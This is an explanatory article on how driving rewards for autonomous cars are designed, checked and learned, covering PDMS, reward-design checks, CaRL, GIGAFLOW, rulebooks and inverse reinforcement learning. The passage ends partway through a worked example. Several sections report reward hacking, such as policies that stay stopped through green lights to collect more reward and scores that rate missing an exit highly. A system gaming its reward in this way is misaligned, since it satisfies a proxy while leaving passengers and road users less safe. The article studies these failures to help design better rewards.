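# Learned and uncertainty-aware rewards for autonomous driving: how they replace hand-written ones, and how they fail

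## What a driving reward does and where it comes from

Several times a second, the software that drives an autonomous car must choose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. In many current systems, a single neural network does this by taking in camera images, the car's speed and a route instruction, and producing a planned path for the next few seconds. Developers usually train the network in two stages. First, it learns to copy recorded human driving. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, it produces its own plans, a rule called the reward function gives each plan a numerical score, and developers adjust the network to make high-scoring plans more likely. If the reward function omits something that matters on the road, this second stage doesn't teach it.

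### Policy, reward and return

Take a car on a motorway, behind a slow lorry, with its exit a few hundred metres ahead. The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: where the car and the lorry are, how fast they move, how the lanes run, where the route goes. An *action* is a steering and acceleration command or, in systems that plan ahead, a whole *trajectory*, meaning a sequence of positions and speeds over time. The *policy* is the function that turns what the car observes of the state into an action. After each action the car finds itself in a new state, and the reward function gives that step a number, the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, which Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, write as

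$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value makes the policy short-sighted. Traffic is unpredictable, so the same policy earns different returns on different days. Training therefore aims to maximize the *expected return*, the average over everything that might happen.

Some invented numbers show what this implies. Suppose the reward is 1 for each second at the desired speed, 0.6 for each second stuck behind the lorry, and −100 for a crash, added up over ten seconds without discounting. Staying behind the lorry returns 6. Overtaking returns 10 if it succeeds, but suppose one attempt in fifty ends in a crash and returns −100. The expected return of overtaking is then 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, which is more than 6, so training pushes the policy to overtake despite the crashes. With a crash penalty of −300, the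 expected return drops to 3.8 and the policy stays behind the lorry. Whoever chose −100 probably did not mean to accept a 2% crash rate, and would have to do this calculation to find out that the reward led to one.

### Why copying human drivers is not enough

Imitation learning needs no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers collect pairs of situations and human actions and train the policy to reproduce the actions. Recorded driving is plentiful and the resulting behaviour looks natural. But errors can compound in *closed loop*, when the policy's actions change what it sees next. The human drivers in the recordings are nearly always close to the lane centre, so a policy that drifts a little reaches a state slightly unlike anything in its data. Its next action is then likely to be slightly worse, which can take the car further from the lane centre and towards the kerb.

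Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps of its own driving. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, that is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent. This is a worst case, but some problems reach it. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with these answers added to the data. The errors then grow in proportion to T, provided that the expert could have recovered quickly from the learner's mistakes. DAgger requires an expert who can keep answering questions about situations that a sensible driver would not have entered.

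Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at the robotaxi company Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* that behaviour cloning was inadequate for complex driving even with 30 million examples. They disturbed the recorded trajectories so that the data included collisions and departures from the road, and added training penalties that partly serve as a reward by discouraging those events.

Imitation has two further weaknesses. First, it measures closeness to the human path, and closeness is a poor guide to quality. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that two trajectories can be equally far from the human's while one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates for no reason. Second, the events that matter most rarely occur in the data, which Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) list as a structural limit in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous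 Driving Training*. Most driving is very easy. On one large public dataset, a "driver" that only holds its current speed and heading scores 79 per cent on a standard measure on which the human drivers score 91.

Reinforcement learning addresses both weaknesses, because a reward can penalise a collision however rarely one appears in the recordings. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, gave an early large-scale demonstration, also at Waymo, using over 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving. Their simple reward is zero while the car keeps at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge, and it falls in proportion as the car comes closer, reaching −0.6 at 0.4 metres from another vehicle. They added this reward to an ordinary imitation objective, and failures on the hardest one per cent of scenarios fell by more than 38 per cent compared with imitation alone.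 A failure meant a collision or leaving the road, which is almost exactly what the reward penalised, so the result mostly confirms that the policy learned what the reward specified. When trained on the reward without imitation, the policy swerved and accelerated abruptly, which shows that the imitation objective had been supplying the driving behaviour that the reward left out.

Developers still typically train a driving policy by imitation first, then refine it with reinforcement learning. According to Yang and colleagues, most of this refinement now uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy produces several trajectories for the same scene, the reward function scores each one, and the update makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Developers often add a term that penalises the policy for moving far from the imitation policy it started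 from. If all the trajectories in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that scene.

### The true objective and the proxy

Roughly, people want a car to reach its destination without hurting anyone, breaking the law, frightening its passengers or confusing cyclists. This is the *true objective*, and no one can write it down in full. Training therefore uses a *proxy reward* in its place. The two agree on most ordinary driving, which makes the proxy useful, but training searches for whatever raises the proxy, including behaviour on which they disagree. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, occurs when the proxy reward goes up while the true objective gets worse. This happens on a small scale in the motorway example, where a policy that switches from following the lorry to overtaking it raises its score from 6 to 7.8 but starts having crashes. Yang and colleagues describe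 a common way this happens in rewards with several components, where a policy can raise the total through an easy component without driving better overall.

A hand-written rule returns a number for every trajectory but doesn't indicate how reliable that number is. A *reward model*, a network trained to predict the reward of a trajectory, can in principle also estimate its own uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data, as when a reward model trained on dry roads has to score a plan on snow. Training on data from snowy roads would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the outcomes or in the human labels, as when raters split evenly over whether a gap in traffic was wide enough. Asking more raters would measure the split more precisely but would not help predict the next rater's answer.

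Engineers can get a reward in three ways. They can write rules, as Lu and colleagues did, and check the result for trade-offs like the one on the motorway. They can infer a reward from human demonstrations by assuming that the drivers were roughly maximising one. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), and it is difficult because many different rewards can explain the same driving. They can also train a reward model to predict judgements, which come either from people who say which of two trajectories they prefer or from a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together). These methods can overlap, since some reward models learn from the scores of a written rule and so have the same gaps as that rule.

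### The Predictive Driver Model Score

The most important written rule in current research is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). It began inside a hand-built planner that used it to choose among its own candidate trajectories and won a 2023 competition on nuPlan. It then became a benchmark's score, and developers now use it directly as a training reward.

Four research platforms come up repeatedly in this work:

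- nuPlan is a large collection of recorded drives with a simulator that replays or models the surrounding traffic, without camera images.
- NAVSIM shows a policy real sensor data from those drives once, takes a four-second plan, and works out what would have happened if everyone else had moved as recorded.
- CARLA is a simulator that renders artificial streets with computer graphics.
- Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test built on CARLA, with 220 routes across 44 interactive scenarios.

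The benchmark's founding paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), gives the score as

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) give the exact terms in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*. In this field, "ego" means the car under test.

| Term | What it checks over the four seconds | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | The car hits nothing through its own fault | 1; 0.5 after hitting a static object such as a traffic cone; 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle |
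| DAC, drivable area compliance | All corners of the car stay on lanes, intersections or parking areas | 1 or 0 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance along the intended route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | The car is never within 0.9 seconds of a collision, assuming it holds its speed and heading | 1 or 0 |
| C, comfort | Acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits taken from human driving | 1 or 0 |

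A safe plan that covers 80 per cent of the possible distance and gets full marks on the other measures scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.917. A faster plan that covers the full distance but passes too close to another car has EP 1 and TTC 0, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.583. A plan that hits another car scores 0 because NC multiplies everything else.

The ordering is sensible. When the score is used as a training reward, however, what matters is its average over many scenes that look alike to the policy, and the trade-off between progress and safety becomes harder to accept. A collision sets the score for a scene to zero, which loses at most the one point that the scene was worth. A policy that always covers the full distance, and earns full marks whenever it does not crash, therefore beats the safe plan's 0.917 as long as it crashes in fewer than one scene in twelve.

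There is fairly good evidence that the PDMS works as a test. The NAVSIM team ran 151 planners in nuPlan and found that the score tracked closed-loop results better than the older measure, distance from the human path. The top three places in their 2024 competition also stayed the same when they weighted the score's terms equally. But most of the planners in those checks had not been trained to maximise the score, so the checks give little evidence of what happens when planners are. The human drivers score 94.8 on NAVSIM's test scenes, and they lose points almost entirely on progress, where they reach 87.5 per cent of the rule-based planner's distance. In effect, a planner can beat the humans on those scenes only by covering more ground than they did. In the results that Yang and colleagues collected, one planner, EvaDrive, has a reported score of 94.9, but its reported success rate on Bench2Drive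 is about 40 per cent.

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by training a driving model on Bench2Drive with the rule-based PDMS as the reward. In closed loop, the model's driving score rose from 40.2 to 55.0 and its success rate from 14.5 to 25.0 per cent, but its comfort score fell from 42.9 to 14.8. Comfort may have fallen because the PDMS marks it only as pass or fail and gives it the smallest weight.

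The formula has no term for following the route command, so a plan that misses an exit can still score well. Suppose the lorry is gone and the car's route takes the motorway exit on the right, but the policy drives straight on, smoothly, in its lane and well clear of everyone. NC, DAC, TTC and C are all 1. EP measures progress along the intended route, so missing the exit can lower it. But an exit lane runs beside the main carriageway for some distance, and over four seconds the car may advance almost as far along the route's direction as if it had taken the exit. If EP is 0.8, the plan scores 0.917, the same as the safe plan that obeyed the command. Even with no progress along the route, it would score 7/12, or 0.583. The command is also coarse. NAVSIM derives "left", "straight" or "right" from a point on the route 20 metres ahead, which a car at motorway speed passes in under a second.

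Chen and colleagues describe the same failure with a side road, and call the resulting score "misleadingly high". They add a separate command-following term, which is 1 if the plan ends within a set sideways distance of where the human driver ended up and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's second version has no such term. Its Extended PDMS (EPDMS), which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives in full, adds driving direction and traffic-light compliance as multipliers, and adds lane keeping and a second comfort term to the weighted average. None of these additions penalizes a car for driving past its exit. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes one further change, a filter that gives full marks on any term that the human driver also violated in that scene.

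## Checking a hand-written reward, and when it is enough

A hand-written driving reward has to combine everything people want from a car into a single number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is hard and offers eight checks for finding mistakes. It applies them to published rewards, most of which fail. Later projects have still trained good simulated drivers with quite simple hand-written rewards, so a designer needs to know both what the checks catch and how those projects avoided the problem.

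### Why driving is hard to reward

The quality of a drive depends on progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and the effects on everyone outside the car. Knox and colleagues call these attributes, and they come in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between those, or between any of them and a minute saved.

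Even progress is hard to measure well. By the natural measure, the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops exactly halfway averages 50 per cent, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Nearly everyone would rather use the second taxi. How bad it is to be dropped halfway depends on what the passenger was going to do at the destination, which the car doesn't know.

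A designer can combine the attributes by converting each one to money. For some attributes, there is an existing figure to start from. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which lets a designer put a price on a small change in the risk of death. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a driving policy on a reward expressed in money.

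Passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents also want different things, and the right balance between them may differ from city to city. No established method exists for measuring how well a reward serves these groups.

Finally, feedback arrives late. Much of the value of a drive depends on how it ends, and a twenty-minute trip with ten decisions a second contains 12,000 decisions that might be responsible for the result. Designers are therefore tempted to add rewards along the way for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, a practice called *reward shaping*.

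### The eight checks

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for outcomes, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trajectories the opposite way from almost any person |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more crashes per kilometre than people would |
| Learnable loophole | A trained policy shows a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward encourages |
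| Missing attribute | No term covers something that people care about |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a drive |

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and reconstructed the rewards of ten in detail, mostly by writing to the rewards' designers.

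Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly shaped the reward, and two more arguably did. Some rewarded the car for overtaking, while others penalised it for changing lanes, for not steering straight, or for having its indicator on. Each of these can discourage good driving. A penalty on lane changes, for instance, also penalises moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the shaped rewards were among the ten that the team studied in detail, and none of those eight papers separated the shaping hints from the outcomes the designers wanted. Only one discussed the harm, noting that its cars in a racing game missed the fastest line because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

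To test the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crashing car the higher score, though nobody would prefer the crash. In one of the seven, which Jianyu Chen and two co-authors used for urban driving in 2019, a car travelling at 5 metres per second receives almost 5 points every tenth of a second. A collision subtracts 10, which cancels the reward from about two tenths of a second of driving.

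People usually find a loophole only after training, when they notice odd behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest checking for one by editing the recorded trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then computing the return of both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward until it stopped.

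Leaving an attribute out of a reward gives it zero weight. A reward with a term for progress but none for the passengers allows violent braking. Redundancy is harder to see. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the reward counts damage to the car twice. But removing either term would lose something, since the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear.

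The last check matters because the details that papers leave out change what the reward means. Only one of the ten papers gave them all. It set a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian and used a discount factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second. A collision five seconds ahead therefore counts for 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent, of its stated penalty, which a reader couldn't work out from the penalty alone.

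### How many kilometres a crash is worth

The two rewards that scored parking above crashing could still penalize crashes far too lightly. The indifference-point check measures this by finding the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying at home.

Suppose that a parked car scores 0, a completed 10 km trip scores 100, and a car that crashes halfway keeps the 50 points it has earned and pays a penalty *P*. Let *p* be the probability that a trip succeeds. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

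$$0 = 100\,p + (50 - P)(1 - p), \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P - 50}{100}.$$

The ratio on the left is the number of completed trips per crash. Each completed trip adds 10 km and each crashed one adds 5 km, so the distance per crash is

$$10 \times \frac{P - 50}{100} + 5 = \frac{P}{10}\ \text{km}.$$

The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so a crash penalty of *P* cancels the reward for *P*/10 km of driving. A penalty of 100 cancels the reward for a whole trip, but a car that crashes once every 10 km still scores no worse than one that stays parked. At that crash rate, the car completes one trip for every two that end in a crash. Requiring a million kilometres between crashes takes a penalty of 10 million.

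For comparison, American drivers cover about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, which corresponds to a penalty of 8.3 million. A stricter count among ride-hail drivers in San Francisco found one crash every 24,800 km, which corresponds to a penalty of 248,000. The right penalty depends heavily on what counts as a crash, but 100 is far below both figures.

Published rewards have favored driving even at crash rates far above those of human drivers. One of the two that passed the parking test, from 2018 work by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, gave 1 point for getting across, subtracted 10 for a collision, and subtracted 0.01 for each fifth of a second. Waiting out a 20-second episode therefore lost 1 point, and a policy that got across about five times for each crash scored about the same as one that never moved. Knox and colleagues compared all nine rewards with a rough estimate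 of the crash rate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17, made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that estimate would have scored better than not driving.

These were research systems in simulators, one of them the racing game, and nobody proposed putting them on the road. The trained policies also may not have driven as badly as their rewards allowed. A policy will still avoid a crash if it can do so without losing progress. The reward's tolerance for crashes starts to matter when safety and progress conflict.

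### Why a large penalty makes training hard

Designers avoid setting the crash penalty to 10 million, even though the arithmetic is simple, because a new policy drives terribly. Suppose it crashes once per kilometre. Each kilometre then earns 10 points and loses 10 million, while standing still loses nothing. The policy learns to stand still, which is the best choice given how badly it drives, and so never gets the practice it needs to drive better.

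A second difficulty arises later, when crashes have become rare. Suppose a policy crashes exactly once per million kilometres, and each training update uses 10,000 km of driving. About 99 updates in 100 contain no crash and have an average reward of +10 per kilometre, while the remaining one averages about −990. The true average is zero, but almost no single update gives an estimate close to it.

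Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably, for example one trained by imitation. Another option is to begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to the intended value as the policy improves. They insist that this final value is part of the task's definition, and that a designer shouldn't permanently lower it to make learning easier.

The third option is to give hints that provably leave the best policy unchanged. The standard method is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that says roughly how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* the amount

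$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The car gains points when it moves to a more promising state and loses them when it leaves. Over a whole drive the intermediate terms cancel, so if the potential is zero when the drive ends, the discounted hints add up to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the car started. Every policy gets the same total from the hints, so they can't change which policy is best.

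On the same 10 km trip, with no discounting, let Φ be the number of kilometres covered so far. The car gains 1 point for each kilometre. If it arrives, Φ drops from 10 to 0 and the car loses 10 points. If it crashes halfway, it loses 5, and if it never moves, it has no points to lose. The hints total zero in all three cases, but during the drive the learner still gets feedback that it is heading the right way. An ordinary progress bonus has no deduction at the end, so a car that crashes halfway keeps its 5 points. A penalty on distance from the lane centre isn't cancelled at the end either, so the points deducted at every step are never restored.

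Potential-based shaping helps with late feedback, but it doesn't reduce the 10 million because it is designed to leave the original reward's trade-offs unchanged.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams that Knox and colleagues wrote to described how they had designed their reward. All eight wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, then changed the weights or terms and retrained until the driving was satisfactory.

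A reward tuned by trial and error may stop working after tuning, because the designer fits it to one learning algorithm, usually with short training runs, and then typically trains the final policy for longer. A weight may look fine after a day of training only because the policy has not yet learned to exploit it. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, since the reward suits the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and when a trained policy's behaviour shows the designer something new about what people want.

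*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) confirmed, in computational experiments on a toy problem rather than driving, that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with those and poorly with others. The study also observed experts designing rewards by hand and found signs of the same overfitting. The experts tended to score each state and action by how good it seemed in isolation, although the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. In driving, this mistake might look like giving 0.5 for each second at a sensible speed and 10 for arriving. Each number seems reasonable, but a car that circles the block for more than 20 extra seconds gets more reward from the detour than from arriving, and if nothing ends the drive, it gets the most reward by never arriving.

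### CaRL: paying for one thing

The strongest argument for written rewards is that the early ones were bad in avoidable ways. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trace much of the trouble to adding up many terms, and propose a reward that pays only for completing the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route that the car completed in this time step, so completing the whole route earns 100 points before penalties. Each *p* is a soft penalty, a factor that is normally 1 and falls below 1 while the car is, for example, speeding. A major infraction such as a collision ends the drive. *T* is a small extra penalty at the end of the drive, 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for anything else.

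The multiplication matters because the car can earn reward for each stretch of road only once, so it can't make up elsewhere what it loses by speeding there. The finite total also rules out a loophole that the team found in the reward of Roach, a popular planner for the CARLA simulator. Roach's car earns reward at every step for matching an ideal speed, which hand-written rules set to zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and collect more reward at the next red. Many eventually stopped doing this, but even the final policies approached green lights unusually slowly.

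Jaeger and colleagues found that which reward worked better depended on batch size. They trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. With batches of 256 samples per update, Roach's reward led to a score of 34 and the simple one to 21, which fit the reputation of simple rewards for giving too little guidance. With batches of 1,024, the score fell to 2 under Roach's reward and rose to 38 under the simple one. The policy trained on Roach's reward had got stuck standing still on many routes, where it received the full reward for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches smooth out the noise that would otherwise have got it moving again.

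Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, so training with the simple reward could use far more data. Training on 300 million samples took about a week on one eight-GPU machine, and the score on CARLA reached 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, and an imitation planner scored 62. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 90.6 with reactive traffic, against 82.7 for the best planner trained purely by imitation. Hand-written planners still did better on both platforms, with 73 on CARLA and 92.1 on nuPlan, although the one on CARLA was given the type of hazard in advance.

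CaRL's reward fails the parking test. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty *T* small on purpose, so that an untrained policy isn't penalised for starting to drive, and rely on the loss of future points to discourage crashes. This works as long as there is a safe way to carry on. If the car is stuck halfway behind an obstacle that will never move, waiting leaves it with 50 points. Forcing its way past leaves it with 100 if it succeeds and 49 if it crashes, so trying has the higher expected reward at any crash risk below 98 per cent.

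The system has other limits. It receives the exact positions of everything around it, whereas a real car would have to work from camera images, and nobody has tried it on a road. The team set wide limits on acceleration because CARLA has no human data on comfort, and they warn that the ride might be unpleasant. The system's two main failures in CARLA are missing motorway exits and being hit from behind in scenarios where another car runs a red light.

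### GIGAFLOW: letting scale do the work

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, took the idea much further. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, fills a town with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by copies of the same small network, so the traffic improves as the policy does. This method, called *self-play*, is also behind the best Go programs. The training uses no human driving data.

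The reward is positive for reaching a goal and negative for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Another term encourages driving in the centre of the lane, which counts as shaping under Knox and colleagues' definition. Unusually, each simulated driver gets its own random weights, which the network receives as an input. Some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No driver can see the others' weights, so the policy has to cope with all these driving styles. After training, an engineer can choose a style by setting the weights, without retraining.

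One full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine. At the stated rate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000. This scale largely removes the problem of rare crashes. The simulator covers 7.2 million km an hour, so even a policy that crashed once per million kilometres would produce about seven crashes an hour to learn from. The team also discards up to 80 per cent of the samples, those in which things went about as expected.

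The same policy beat the previous best specialised systems on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recorded drives, without training on any of the three. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that the policy caused five and could have avoided those. In most of the others, the policy's car already overlapped something when the scenario began, or a simulated driver swerved into the car. This is the researchers' own assessment, but they published the videos.

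In a separate long test, the cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents, several times the American figure of 829,000 km per reported crash. The two numbers are hard to compare because real traffic includes people who are late, tired or on the phone, while every other driver in the test was a copy of the same policy with its weights set to favour safety. The team had also reduced the random disturbances used in training.

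GIGAFLOW also leaves out perception, since its drivers receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, with some noise. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes self-play from rendered camera views, but with DAgger instead of reinforcement learning, because large networks need a method that learns from fewer samples. *TerraZero* (2026) points to two more limits, the synthetic maps and the uniform way the simulated vehicles move. The result has also been hard to reproduce. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), trained with different software and a modified procedure, did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance.

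### A safety reward on top of imitation

A written reward can be much shorter if something else supplies the ordinary driving. In the Waymo experiment described earlier, Lu and colleagues trained the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where *R* only penalises coming too close to other vehicles or to the road edge. The second term is imitation: it is high when the policy gives high probability to what human drivers did in the recordings. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy. In situations unlike anything in the recordings, the reward takes over.

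This reward has the opposite fault from CaRL's. It scores parking above crashing, but it also scores parking in a clear space as highly as a perfect drive, since both get zero. Consistent with this, a policy trained on the reward alone covered 71 per cent of the human drivers' distance, compared with 98 per cent for plain imitation and 88 per cent for the two combined. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the loss with little effect on safety, but a large one made safety worse, so the problem of choosing weights returns.

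The safety gain also came mostly in the hardest scenarios. Over the full test set, the combined method failed in 2.81 per cent of scenarios, compared with 2.45 per cent for an imitation method that also trained in closed loop. This difference is about the size of the variation between training runs, so the reward did not clearly improve ordinary driving.

Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method. The combined method's reward has no term for lanes, and seven of its failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly. None of the imitation method's did. In another 15 of the combined method's failures, and six of the imitation method's, a recorded vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Those collisions are due more to the replayed traffic, which can't brake, than to the policy.

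### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

All of these rewards add or multiply their terms, so enough progress can make up for some risk. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, avoid this by ranking driving rules by priority. They developed the method at the self-driving company nuTonomy, whose cars used it for planning.

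A rule gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as possible. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities between them. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less.

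A car that comes up behind an obstacle in its lane can stop, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room. Everyone agrees that getting past has priority over a short path. A rulebook can rank lane keeping against clearance without anyone having to decide how many centimetres of clearance equal one lane violation. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses the boundary if clearance does. If the rulebook doesn't rank the two, both manoeuvres are acceptable and the manufacturer may choose.

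However, someone must choose the ranking, and that choice can make a crash worse. In one demonstration, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and so hits at a lower speed. When the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, the planner stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed, which reduces the manufacturer's liability but makes the crash more severe.

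Strict ranking also works poorly when outcomes are uncertain. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so if the top rule counted expected collisions, staying parked would rank above any trip, however small the risk or urgent the journey. The earlier calculation would then have no indifference point. Censi and colleagues avoid the issue by ranking definite outcomes, which suits a planner comparing a handful of predicted paths. Reinforcement learning has to average over uncertain outcomes, and turning the ranks into large weights to do that would bring back the 10 million penalty.

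nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Apart from human safety at the top, they regard the priorities between groups of rules as open to debate, and think that regulators should settle the important ones after public discussion. Their experiments show that changing the rulebook changes the planned path as intended. They report no failure rates, so there is no way to compare rulebooks with the other approaches on safety.

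### What the written rewards leave out

None of these systems has a reward term for frightening a passenger by braking later than they would have. The braking may be safe, and a limit on acceleration won't catch the problem because the fear comes before the car slows down. The systems also have no term for behaving as other people expect. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, since a policy that only maximises reward may drive in ways that people can't predict or coordinate with. It adds a reward from a model trained on human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also adds a small amount of human driving data to self-play.

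Benchmark scores are little help in finding such gaps, because the benchmarks are written rules too. Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward so that the best policy under it is also the best under CARLA's driving score, so that score cannot reveal anything missing from both. Benchmarks can also disagree with each other. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues observe that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalize it at all.

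Even a hand-written reward with the right terms needs numbers that can't be derived from first principles, such as how much room to leave when passing a parked car. This clearance varies from city to city, and everyday local driving provides many examples of it. Censi and colleagues therefore recommend writing the safety rules by hand and learning quantities like clearance from recorded driving.

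## Learning a reward from recorded human driving

Thousands of recordings of drivers passing parked cars show how much delay drivers accept in exchange for more clearance. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a reward that would explain such choices. Most of the driving studies below use maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and three co-authors published in 2008.

### From a recorded choice to new weights

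A designer first lists *features*, numbers that describe a trajectory, such as its hardest braking or its smallest gap to another car. The *cost* of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, and the reward is the cost with its sign reversed. A program then generates several candidate trajectories for the recorded scene, and the model gives each candidate ξᵢ a probability that falls as its cost *c* rises:

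$$P(\xi_i) = \frac{e^{-c(\xi_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-c(\xi_j)}}, \qquad c(\xi) = \sum_k w_k f_k(\xi)$$

Each extra unit of cost divides a candidate's probability by about 2.7, so the model allows for drivers who usually, but not always, pick the best option. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the method is called "maximum entropy" because the formula matches the human's average features and is otherwise as random as possible.

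Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For a human choice ξ*, the gradient for weight *k* is

$$\frac{\partial \log P(\xi^*)}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i P(\xi_i)\, f_k(\xi_i) - f_k(\xi^*)$$

Training adjusts each feature's penalty weight according to the model's average for that feature minus the human's value. If the model passes closer to parked cars than people do, the penalty weight on closeness goes up. The weights settle when the model's average matches the human average over many recordings.

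Suppose a car approaches a parked van. The designer uses two features, closeness (1 for a tight pass, 0 otherwise) and seconds of delay. Both weights start at 1. The human driver slows down and passes wide.

| Candidate | Closeness | Delay | Cost before | Probability before | Cost after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close without slowing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
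| Slow down and pass wide | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Wait, then pass wide | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.04 | 1.32 | 0.26 |

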